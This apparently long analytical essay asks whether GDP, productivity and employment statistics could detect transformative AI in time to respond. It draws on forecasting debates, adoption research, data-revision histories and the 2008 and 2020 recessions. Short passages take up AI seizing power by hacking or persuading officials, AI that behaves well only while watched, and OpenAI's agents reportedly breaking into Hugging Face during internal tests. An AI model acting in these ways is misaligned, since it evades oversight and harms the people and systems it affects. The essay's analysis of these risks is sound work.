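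Faster progress makes the delay in economic statistics a bigger problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 happen ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, so the whole project fits between two quarterly GDP releases. The paper also predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Many of the goods and services people spend most on are in the slower group.

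### Chips, money, factories and users

Kokotajlo's argument holds only if d, the lag before the decisive event, is short. But d might not be short, because the event could require things that take time to build or buy, and building or buying them would show up in economic data.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could already run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). Models in one benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power as today's, and that all of the company's capacity goes to research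 rather than customers. Still, a tenth of the capacity would amount to 2 million researchers at the central estimate, while leading companies employ thousands. A company might therefore be able to start using AI researchers without any new chips.

An intelligence explosion might need many new chips and data centres to continue. AI research uses computing power for experiments. If experiments need proportionally more of it as AI models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Companies would then have to build more chips and data centres, which takes years and shows up in investment and construction figures. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed.

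Some of that investment is already visible, with leading AI companies deploying more capital relative to US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But a data centre looks the same in the accounts whether it serves customers or runs automated researchers. Investment figures therefore show how much computing power companies are buying, but are a much weaker guide to how close those companies are to automating research.

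In the 2021 exchange, Christiano expected spending to rise conspicuously before the decisive event. He put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and on computer hardware research at about $100 billion, and expected something more like trillions by then, along with soaring company valuations and fierce bidding for components. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He granted that spending hundreds of billions on AI could add a similar amount to world GDP, but that is only a few tenths of a percent of an economy of more than $100 trillion. He also pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had risen sharply in value without much effect on housing or steel.

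Later in the conversation he went further, writing that even if a trillion dollars went into AI research, the decisive system could be an odd prototype off to one side that few investors had noticed. That is possible, but it makes his view compatible with almost any investment data. Christiano had already complained that he couldn't tell what the view ruled out.

Factories matter in only some of the scenarios. An AI that seized power with robots or new weapons would need experiments, specialised materials and supply chains, and Chan and colleagues note that these could slow down even superhuman AI. The same obstacles would delay economic growth, so g and d would both be long and the statistics would have a better chance of warning in time. An AI that seized power by hacking computers or persuading officials could avoid most of these obstacles. Persuading the general public would require many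 millions of users, who would show up in the companies' usage figures long before they affected GDP.

The view that decisive events come first is strongest for events that happen through software or inside a few institutions, and much weaker for events that depend on large-scale physical production.

### What would count against the view

Christiano proposed testing whether the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this would very likely happen, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic or similar slump. He agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, though his model didn't strictly rule it out. Such growth would count against Yudkowsky's view, but ordinary growth wouldn't show that he was right, because everyone in the debate expects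 ordinary growth for a while.

Earlier evidence would have to come from the lags themselves. If weaker AI raised output in housebuilding, medicine or transport within a year or two of its release, g would be short even where regulation is heaviest, and much of Yudkowsky's case would fail. If research inside AI companies slowed whenever they couldn't buy more chips, d would probably be long. If companies sold their best systems as soon as they began using them internally, the economy would start to benefit at about the same time as AI research did. If they kept them back for longer and longer, the economy would benefit later than AI research, and the statistics would describe the effects of systems that the companies had already replaced.

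## The view that slow adoption leaves time for the statistics to register AI

Kokotajlo's argument works only if the decisive event comes soon after dangerous AI exists, while growth takes much longer to respond. Others think both the event and the growth would come slowly, because AI has little effect, good or bad, until people and organisations use it. On this view, GDP and employment figures would lag a system's invention by many years but its effects by much less.

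Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Their median forecast is that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they give no probabilities for faster outcomes.

### Invention, application and adoption

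Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and many such decisions add up to diffusion. Invention can speed up while the later steps continue at their usual pace.

The later steps are slow partly because developers of products whose mistakes can do serious harm have to learn from real use, and can't expand until the previous round has proved safe. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned the game in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took over two decades because each round put people at risk. The later steps are also slow because much of what an organisation knows isn't written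 down, so each one may have to work out separately how to use AI.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The two looked at about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health-records company Epic, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is known too late to be useful.

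The number of people using AI can also overstate how much they use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt that there will be a sudden jump. First, even a sudden improvement in methods has to be built into products and adopted. Second, when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, some of them new, so there is no single moment when AI automates most of the economy. They expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually too, but say their conclusion would hold even if progress in methods could speed up without limit, because both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment.

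Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that this reasoning applies to normal technologies, such as self-driving cars, which advance through lessons that developers can learn only from actual use. AlphaZero, by contrast, improved entirely in the lab. AI research is closer to AlphaZero because it is mostly digital, so its methods could improve very quickly. The argument that the consequences will be slow would then depend entirely on the claim that risks arise only after deployment.

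If serious harms do wait for wide adoption, there is easily enough time to detect AI's effect in the statistics and respond. Suppose AI takes over an extra 2.5% of working hours each year, and serious harm becomes possible only when it does 30% of the work, in year 12. Productivity growth would rise by about 2.5 percentage points, which might be visible after two years. Adding the 19 months it took in the earlier illustration to publish the data, rule out a blip and respond, the response would be complete during year 4, about eight years before serious harm becomes possible.

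Slower diffusion would put the harm off for longer, but it would also make the extra growth easier to mistake for normal variation.

Some consequences of AI adoption wouldn't show up in economic data however slowly adoption happened. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that AI companions and the harmful effects of overly flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Both came with mass use, as the view predicts, but output and employment figures don't measure them.

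### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The main historical precedent is electrification, as described in a study by the economist Paul David that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay summarises. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were common but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners found that switching to electricity did not save them much. The gains came once they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant reorganising work and changing how they hired and trained people.

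This precedent supports slow diffusion, but factories are harder to reorganize than software teams, and Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in little more than a year. The precedent is probably a better guide to manufacturing and hospitals than to AI companies. It also gives less reason to expect timely statistics than to expect slow change, because productivity figures lagged even when the technology was already in wide use.

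The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how productivity figures can be wrong while firms are adopting a new general-purpose technology. To benefit from the technology, firms have to build intangible assets, such as retrained staff and redesigned processes. The national accounts count purchased software and research as investment but leave out most of these other assets. While firms are building them, their workers' time counts as input but much of what they produce doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls or grows more slowly than true productivity. Later the assets raise sales, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. The economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

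Suppose 100 workers each produce $1 of goods a year. For four years, firms take four of them off production to redesign work around AI. Each worker-year of redesign adds $0.50 to output in every later year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Measured growth | Output including redesign | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 | – | $100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | $96 | −4.0% | $100 | 0% |
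| 2 | 4 | $98 | 2.1% | $102 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4 | $100 | 2.0% | $104 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4 | $102 | 2.0% | $106 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | $108 | 5.9% | $108 | 1.9% |

The column for output including redesign values the redesign work at its cost, $1 per worker. In year 1, the statistics show a false recession. In year 5, as the reorganisation ends, they show a boom three times as large as true growth. Someone who took that boom as the start of AI's impact would be four years late.

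The J-curve helps explain, on the slow-adoption view, why productivity can look ordinary while firms are adopting AI. But it also weakens the claim that the statistics will show AI's consequences in time. In the example, measured output doesn't pass its starting level until year 4, the last year of the reorganisation. Any harm that comes with adoption could therefore occur while the figures are flat.

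The J-curve also makes it harder to cite ordinary economic figures in support of the view. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's labour-market effects will be slow, partly because GDP growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. Slow adoption would be expected to produce average growth, but rapid adoption could too while firms are still building intangible assets.

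### Weak links

Output might grow slowly even if firms adopted AI quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones limit total output. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs people to lay the bricks.

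In the simplest version of their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3. Because ρ is negative, a task with unlimited output adds zero to the sum, so the other tasks alone determine Y. If every task but one had unlimited output, Y would equal the output of the remaining one.

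Suppose all tasks start out equally important and AI makes a share s of them free. Output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if the displaced workers stay idle, and by (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.16 times |
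| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |

Unlimited free output in a tenth of all tasks would raise GDP by between 5% and 16%. Computers have followed this pattern. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because their price fell faster than their use grew.

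Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950. Weak links quickly limit the gains from better machines on the same tasks, so most growth comes from moving machines into new tasks.

AI therefore raises growth slowly in their simulations. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier draft had output only 4% higher by 2040. That is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be very hard to detect in the official figures. The statistics would be more likely to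 register AI in the faster simulation, because growth would speed up for decades before the explosion.

Growth depends heavily on the pace of automation, as the table shows. If AI made half of all tasks free over 20 years and workers moved to the rest, output would grow by about 5% a year from this alone. If the same change took five years, output would grow by about 22% a year, enough to double in less than four years. So weak links limit the growth a given amount of automation can produce, but they don't show that automation itself will be slow. Jones and Tonetti get their slow path by fitting the model to the past, and people who expect an intelligence explosion reject that step.

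Some of the inputs are also rough. The value of 0.3 comes from research on how easily firms substitute machines for labour, which gives estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that those estimates are an upper limit for σ. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, which they call their "heroic measurement", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary.

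### Harm that needs little adoption

The strongest reply to the slow-adoption view is that a few aggressive adopters may be enough to set the pace. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo works with, makes this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and contrasts it with Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on the most cautious adopters. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

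Such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor point out in adoption figures. The group replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a policy from a chatbot in a single session. It also says the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. The US Defense Department had recently signed contracts with four AI companies for $800 million, about 0.003% of US GDP. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover one of the most likely routes to a decisive event.

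The weak-links model suggests that harm could come faster than benefits. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can be very costly, such as when a bad actor uses AI to hack the financial system. With σ still at 0.3, unlimited output from a group of tasks that makes up 2% of the economy would raise total output by about 1%, while a 90% cut in that group's output would reduce the total by about half. In reality, people would find substitutes and workarounds, so the loss would be smaller, but an attacker would still need to affect far less of the economy than an innovator would to have a similar effect.

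Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, saying in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society can prepare. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders gained from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Biological attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA.

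They don't expect this to be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also say that adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months, and that the US government has done little to prepare. They recommend strengthening defences before attacks come. GDP and employment figures can't show when to start, because an attack that doesn't depend on adoption wouldn't appear in them until it had done its damage.

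Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their adoption argument to AI that acts against its developers' wishes. They say a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, so an AI that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail early. This is reasonable for an AI that makes obvious mistakes, but weaker for one that behaves well only while people are watching, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an engineering problem that developers can solve. Harm can also happen before customers decide whether to trust a system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

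## How late official figures arrive and how far they are revised

The earlier illustration of the timing test allowed one month for publication and six months to tell a signal from noise. GDP estimates come out about a month after each quarter ends, but a change in the economy takes about four to seven months to show up fully in them. Six months is enough to tell a signal from noise only if growth rises by about 3 percentage points or more.

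### The release calendar

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates each quarter's GDP three times, about a month apart. BEA (2026) released its advance estimate for April to June 2026 on 30 July and scheduled the second for 26 August, and BEA's *Release Schedule* listed the third for 30 September. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) needs BEA's output data to calculate labour productivity, so it publishes its productivity figures about a week after BEA's estimates. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026) came out on 6 August, and *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) on 3 September.

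| Statistic | Period | First figure, days after the period ends | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | Month | Usually 1–9 | Next two monthly reports, then a yearly correction |
| GDP | Quarter | 28–30 | After 56–57 days and about 90 days, then yearly |
| Labour productivity | Quarter | 36–37 | After about 65 days, then as GDP and hours change |
| Total factor productivity | Year | About 80 | Yearly |

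The euro area's first GDP estimate also takes about 30 days, and the UK's takes about 45. Total factor productivity figures take much longer because BLS publishes them once a year, usually in March. If AI began to raise total factor productivity in January 2027, the first official figure to include the change would come out around March 2028.

The table counts days from the end of each period, but a change usually starts partway through one. Suppose output jumps on 15 August 2026. The estimate for July to September, due on 29 October, would include only about half of the jump, because the quarter was half over. The first quarter entirely after the jump is October to December, and BEA's *Release Schedule* for 2027 lists that estimate for 28 January, 166 days after the jump. The same estimate would come about four months after a jump on 30 September, and nearly seven months after a jump in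 the first days of July.

BEA then keeps revising its figures for years. Every year it adds survey and tax data that are only available annually, and these updates typically go back at least five years (BEA, 2024). The 2024 update went back to 2019, so BEA could still revise its 2026 figures in 2031. It also does a more thorough update about every five years, most recently in 2023.

Government shutdowns can delay official figures. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) appeared on 8 January 2026, 100 days after the quarter ended instead of the usual 36 or so. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* attributes the delay to the 43-day federal shutdown in the autumn. Figures for the next quarter came out on 5 March, about four weeks late, and BEA's *Announcements* (2026) reports a two-week delay to the December trade figures.

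The jobs report returned to its normal schedule sooner. According to Bloomberg's *US productivity accelerates to fastest pace in two years* (2026), the December report was due on 9 January. But BLS never ran its household survey for October 2025 and can't interview people about that month afterwards, so the US has no official unemployment rate for it.

### How far the figures move afterwards

BEA's first estimate of quarterly growth usually changes by about half a percentage point in the second estimate, and by a little over one point after all later updates. These are annualised rates, which show how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. Revisions can be much larger in recessions, as in 2008.

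Recent revisions have been fairly large. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that on 25 November BEA raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, when economists had expected 3.6%. Second-quarter growth was first estimated at 1.5%, but Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* (2026) now gives it as 2.2%. Both revisions are as large as the extra growth many economists hope to get from AI. But they are tiny compared with a takeoff in which output grows by a steady 19% a year, doubling in four years.

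Productivity growth figures are revised both up and down. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Fourth Quarter and Annual Averages 2025, Preliminary* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later, FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported the lower figure of 1.8%, and by June it was 1.6%. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026) describes a cut from 0.8% to 0.3%, mainly because output had grown less than BLS first thought. By September the figure had been revised back up to 0.8%.

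The share of output that goes to workers is another example. In September, BLS put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In November, it put the third quarter at 53.0% and called that the lowest too, so it must have raised the second-quarter figure in between. People would expect the labour share to fall if machines were taking over work. The steady decline over many years is real, but revisions may erase a record low in any one quarter.

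Jobs figures come out fastest and have had the most striking corrections. The monthly report relies on a sample of employers. Once a year, BLS replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count, taken mostly from employers' unemployment insurance tax records. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated in September 2025 that the survey had overstated employment that March by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. The average correction over ten years is 0.2% in either direction, or about 315,000 jobs based on the March 2024 count of 157.5 million (BLS 2025).

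Reuters reports that the final correction, in February 2026, lowered the job count by 862,000, or by 898,000 after seasonal adjustment. BLS also cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 a month to 15,000. Sheehan (2026), in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, notes that the final correction for 2024 was also downward, by 598,000.

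The latest correction is much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) lowers employment in March 2026 by 79,000, or 0.1%. The final figure is due in February 2027. A Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd attributes the unusually large corrections since the pandemic to problems with BLS's model and to low response rates.

Over the year to March 2025, the monthly reports overstated job growth by about 75,000 a month. An error of this size could have hidden the loss of 75,000 jobs a month to AI. The overstatement for April 2024 stayed in the official series for about 21 months. Economists knew sooner from quarterly tax records, and they had forecast a correction of 750,000 to 900,000 jobs before BLS confirmed it. A loss of 5% of all jobs, nearly eight million, would be almost nine times the largest recent correction and would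 be obvious in the first report.

Corrections to job counts also change measured productivity. If BLS finds that employers had 0.6% fewer workers than it thought, and its estimates of total output and hours per worker stay the same, then measured output per hour rises by about 0.6%. This one correction would produce both weaker hiring and stronger productivity, which is the pattern automation should create, so the two changes would be only one piece of evidence for AI's effects.

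### Telling a rise from ordinary variation

Productivity growth jumps around even when nothing lasting has changed. BLS's table of quarterly growth runs from −4.9% to 5.2% between late 2021 and early 2026. Its standard deviation, the typical distance of a quarter from the average, is about 2.7 points. Averaging over n quarters shrinks this noise by the square root of n. A lasting rise of Δ points becomes clear, in the sense that chance alone would produce such an average only 5% of the time, after about

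n = (1.645 × 2.7 / Δ)² quarters

For a rise of one point, n is 19.7, so it takes 20 quarters, or five years. For a rise of ten points, n is 0.2, so one quarter is enough.

Even then, the formula gives only an even chance of success, because the average rise in the data after 20 quarters would be as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. An 80% chance requires replacing 1.645 with 2.49. The last column excludes the first two quarters of 2022, when output fell while hours rose. Without them, the standard deviation is about 1.9.

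| Lasting rise in annual growth | Quarters for an even chance | Quarters for an 80% chance | Quarters for an even chance, without early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 46 | 10 |
| 2 points | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 points | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two bad quarters double the estimated wait for a one-point rise, so the estimates are rough. But rises of four points or more are clear within a year in every column.

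The calculation also makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from the 48 quarters between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, detecting a one-point rise takes about 34 quarters, or eight and a half years, instead of 20 quarters. It also assumes that each quarter's noise is independent of the previous one's, although booms and recessions last several quarters. Finally, it assumes a single check at a fixed time. An analyst who checked every quarter and stopped at the first "clear" result would have far more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

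The rise might also be gradual. If growth rose by one percentage point each year, the average would take about 11 quarters to pass the threshold, and by then growth would be 2.75 points above the old trend. Revisions matter less than any of this. Even if every quarter's figure had a separate error of about one point, the wait for a one-point rise would go from 20 quarters to 23.

Two quarters of data, the six months in the original illustration, give an even chance of detecting a rise of about 3.1 points in annual productivity growth. If AI takes over 10% of working hours in fifteen years, raising annual productivity growth by 0.7 points, the rise takes about ten years to detect. The extra 0.3 points in Jones and Tonetti's simulation would take about 55 years, assuming it all came from productivity. In the gradual version of Christiano's slow takeoff, growth reaches 10% in the first year,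 and a single quarter of data would probably be enough to detect it.

Ordinary noise therefore does little to weaken Christiano's case, as long as growth rises early and by a lot. It is a bigger problem for the slow-adoption view, because the effect of slow diffusion on productivity could go unconfirmed for years.

### How long the 1990s surge took to recognise

The last comparable acceleration in the US came in the mid-1990s. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Pro productivity policies in the US*, attribute a surge in output per hour from 1995 to 2004 mainly to the US role in the global information technology sector. Annual growth rose from about 1.5% to nearly 3%. With today's noise, the formula implies that it would take nine quarters to have an even chance of detecting a rise of 1.5 points.

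The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich reached a similar figure by another method in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007). They found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a change in trend, so they added consumption and workers' pay. In standard growth theory, all three should eventually grow at the same underlying rate, so a shift in all of them is much less likely to be noise. Their model estimates the chance that the economy is on a high-growth trend rather than a low-growth one. They concluded that it would have detected the 1990s shift within two years.

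Two years is probably optimistic for someone living through the change. Kahn and Rich built the model after the surge was well known, and knew what kind of shift to look for. An observer in 1996 would also have had to consider whether the data reflected a temporary boom, a measurement error or a gradual change. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) that the internet's productivity gains in the 1990s were visible "everywhere except in the statistics".

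The extra series may not help early on either. Consumption is useful in the model because people who expect permanently higher incomes should start to spend more straight away, but they have to notice the change first. In his 2026 speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, quoted in the Miami Herald's *Fed's Williams*, New York Fed president John Williams says that spotting structural change as it happens is "extraordinarily difficult" and that expectations adjust gradually. He says an economy with permanently faster productivity growth is likely to behave for a while as if the increase were temporary. If so, consumption would look ordinary at first, and so would anything else that depends on what people expect.

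If AI raised productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, recognizing the increase would therefore probably take at least two years, and longer if firms were still in the early part of the J-curve. A response that takes another year would be complete in year three or later, which is soon enough for Cotra's six-year window but too late for her twelve-month and two-year windows.

### The latest figures

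US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7% and hours only 0.1%. BLS also revised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will probably raise the 3.6% figure too, because BEA has since raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth. Productivity grew 2.1% from a year earlier, the same as its average pace since 1947.

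Productivity growth is more encouraging over a longer period, at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that the November release also raised growth for 2024 to 3.2% and for 2025 to 2.3%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns against reading much into single quarters, but describes generally firm increases since late 2022.

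Over the 27 quarters since 2019, the average is 0.7 points above the old trend, still short of the 0.85 or so that the simple test requires to rule out chance at the 5% level. The real threshold is higher because the pandemic quarters were much noisier than the ones behind the 2.7-point figure. After almost seven years, the acceleration is plausible but unconfirmed.

Even a confirmed acceleration in productivity would not show what caused it. Axios points out that productivity took off before most companies had adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, also finds that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably comes from developments that began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. However, the paper describes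 large and lasting productivity effects as likely and says growth may rise further over the next several years.

Fed officials disagree about how much AI will raise growth. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI could speed up the creation of new ideas and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average" (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues are less optimistic. His vice chairman, Philip Jefferson, expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually" and says the timing is uncertain (Asianet Newsable, *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*). The data don't rule out either forecast. If Jefferson is right, it could take most of a decade of releases to confirm it.

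AI's effect on productivity may appear in some sectors before it appears in the national total. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than both its usual rate and the rate for the whole economy. An early effect would be most likely in this sector because its firms were quick to delegate coding to AI.

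But figures for a single sector are also less reliable than national ones. BLS's preliminary correction for March 2026 raises employment in the information sector by 87,000 jobs, or 3%, while it lowers the national total by only 0.1%. If the final correction confirms this, and hours rise in line with jobs, the level of output per hour in the sector would be about 3% lower than the monthly survey implied. Part of the apparent productivity gain could then be due to workers the survey missed.

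## How soon the statistics registered the 2008 crisis and COVID-19

Ordinary noise can hide a small rise in growth for years, but not a large one. The US recessions that began in December 2007 and February 2020 can be used to test this, because the first developed slowly and the second within days. A fair test uses the figures available at the time, since revised data make both recessions look easier to spot than they were.

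### 2008: a year to confirm a recession

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. Its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) put the start of the recession in December 2007, almost a year earlier.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) explains that the committee waits to declare a recession until activity has fallen far enough to count as one even if it starts rising again immediately. When the committee published that note, the recession was already a few weeks old, and the latest peak on its list was March 2001.

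Until December 2008, everyone else had to rely on releases like these:

| Published | Period covered | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2008 | Jobs, January | −17,000 | – |
| 30 April 2008 | GDP, January to March | +0.6% | +0.9% by July |
| 31 July 2008 | GDP, April to June | +1.9% | +3.3% in August, +2.8% by October |
| 3 October 2008 | Jobs, September | −159,000 | −403,000 by December |
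| 30 October 2008 | GDP, July to September | −0.3% | −0.5% by January |
| 5 December 2008 | Jobs, November | −533,000 | – |
| 30 January 2009 | GDP, October to December | −3.8% | −6.2% in February, −8.9% in July 2011 |

BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2008) for January reported a loss of 17,000 jobs, the first negative figure since August 2003, but described employment as "essentially unchanged" at 138.1 million. *The January Employment Report* (2008), an economist's commentary from the same day, noted that the loss was not significantly different from zero.

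From January to August, according to BLS, employers cut an average of 75,000 jobs a month. At the time, a monthly change had to reach about 104,000 to be statistically significant, so a typical month's loss could have been noise. Several months together were better evidence. If the errors in different months are independent, the total loss over n months is significant once

75,000 × n > 104,000 × √n

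which is true from the second month on. By the spring, someone adding up the losses could have been fairly sure that employment was falling, although the 75,000 average includes some later revisions. They could not have known whether it would fall far enough to make a recession.

The GDP figures were more misleading. On 30 April, BEA (2008) reported first-quarter growth of 0.6%, the same as it had reported for the previous quarter. BEA's July revisions showed that output had shrunk in the last quarter of 2007, but the headline figure was still positive, at 1.9% for the second quarter of 2008 (Baker, 2008, *Soaring Net Exports Lead to 1.9 Percent Growth in Second Quarter*). BEA's *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits, Second Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2008), released on 28 August, raised that figure to 3.3%. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed 18 days later. BEA first published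 a negative headline GDP figure on 30 October, ten months into the recession, in *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008).

After Lehman's collapse, the early figures correctly showed job losses but greatly understated them. BLS first reported 159,000 jobs lost in September, then revised the figure to 284,000 and later to 403,000. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2008) for November attributed the last revision mainly to recalculated seasonal factors, which remove the usual hiring and firing for the time of year, rather than to late replies from employers. The steep losses after September had changed BLS's estimate of what was normal for that month. By November, employers had cut 1.9 million jobs since the recession began, two-thirds of them in the last three months.

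The fourth-quarter GDP estimate had a different problem, which was that BEA didn't have all the December data yet. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) lists the missing data and what BEA assumed instead. Goods exports, excluding gold, had fallen by about 7% in November, and BEA assumed they fell by about 2% in December. A month later, it cut its estimate of growth by 2.4 percentage points, about five times the average revision at that stage. BEA's *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) attributes the change to inventories and exports. The later cut to −8.9% came from fuller surveys. According to BEA (2011), early data are less reliable in recessions because some firms close and others stop answering surveys.

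The first estimate for a quarter in which AI abruptly changed the economy could go wrong in the same way, since BEA would have to guess the missing month from conditions before the change. From 1983 to 2004, BEA's early estimates correctly showed whether GDP was rising or falling 98% of the time, but whether growth was above, near or below trend only a little over three-fifths of the time. Detecting a takeoff requires knowing whether growth is above trend, although a takeoff would stand out more than an ordinary boom.

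### 2020: five days to a record

COVID-19 showed up first in the weekly count of new claims for unemployment insurance. On 26 March, the Labor Department reported 3,283,000 new claims for the week ending 21 March, up from 282,000 the week before (Calculated Risk 2020, *Weekly Initial Unemployment Claims Increase to 3,283,000*). The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982.

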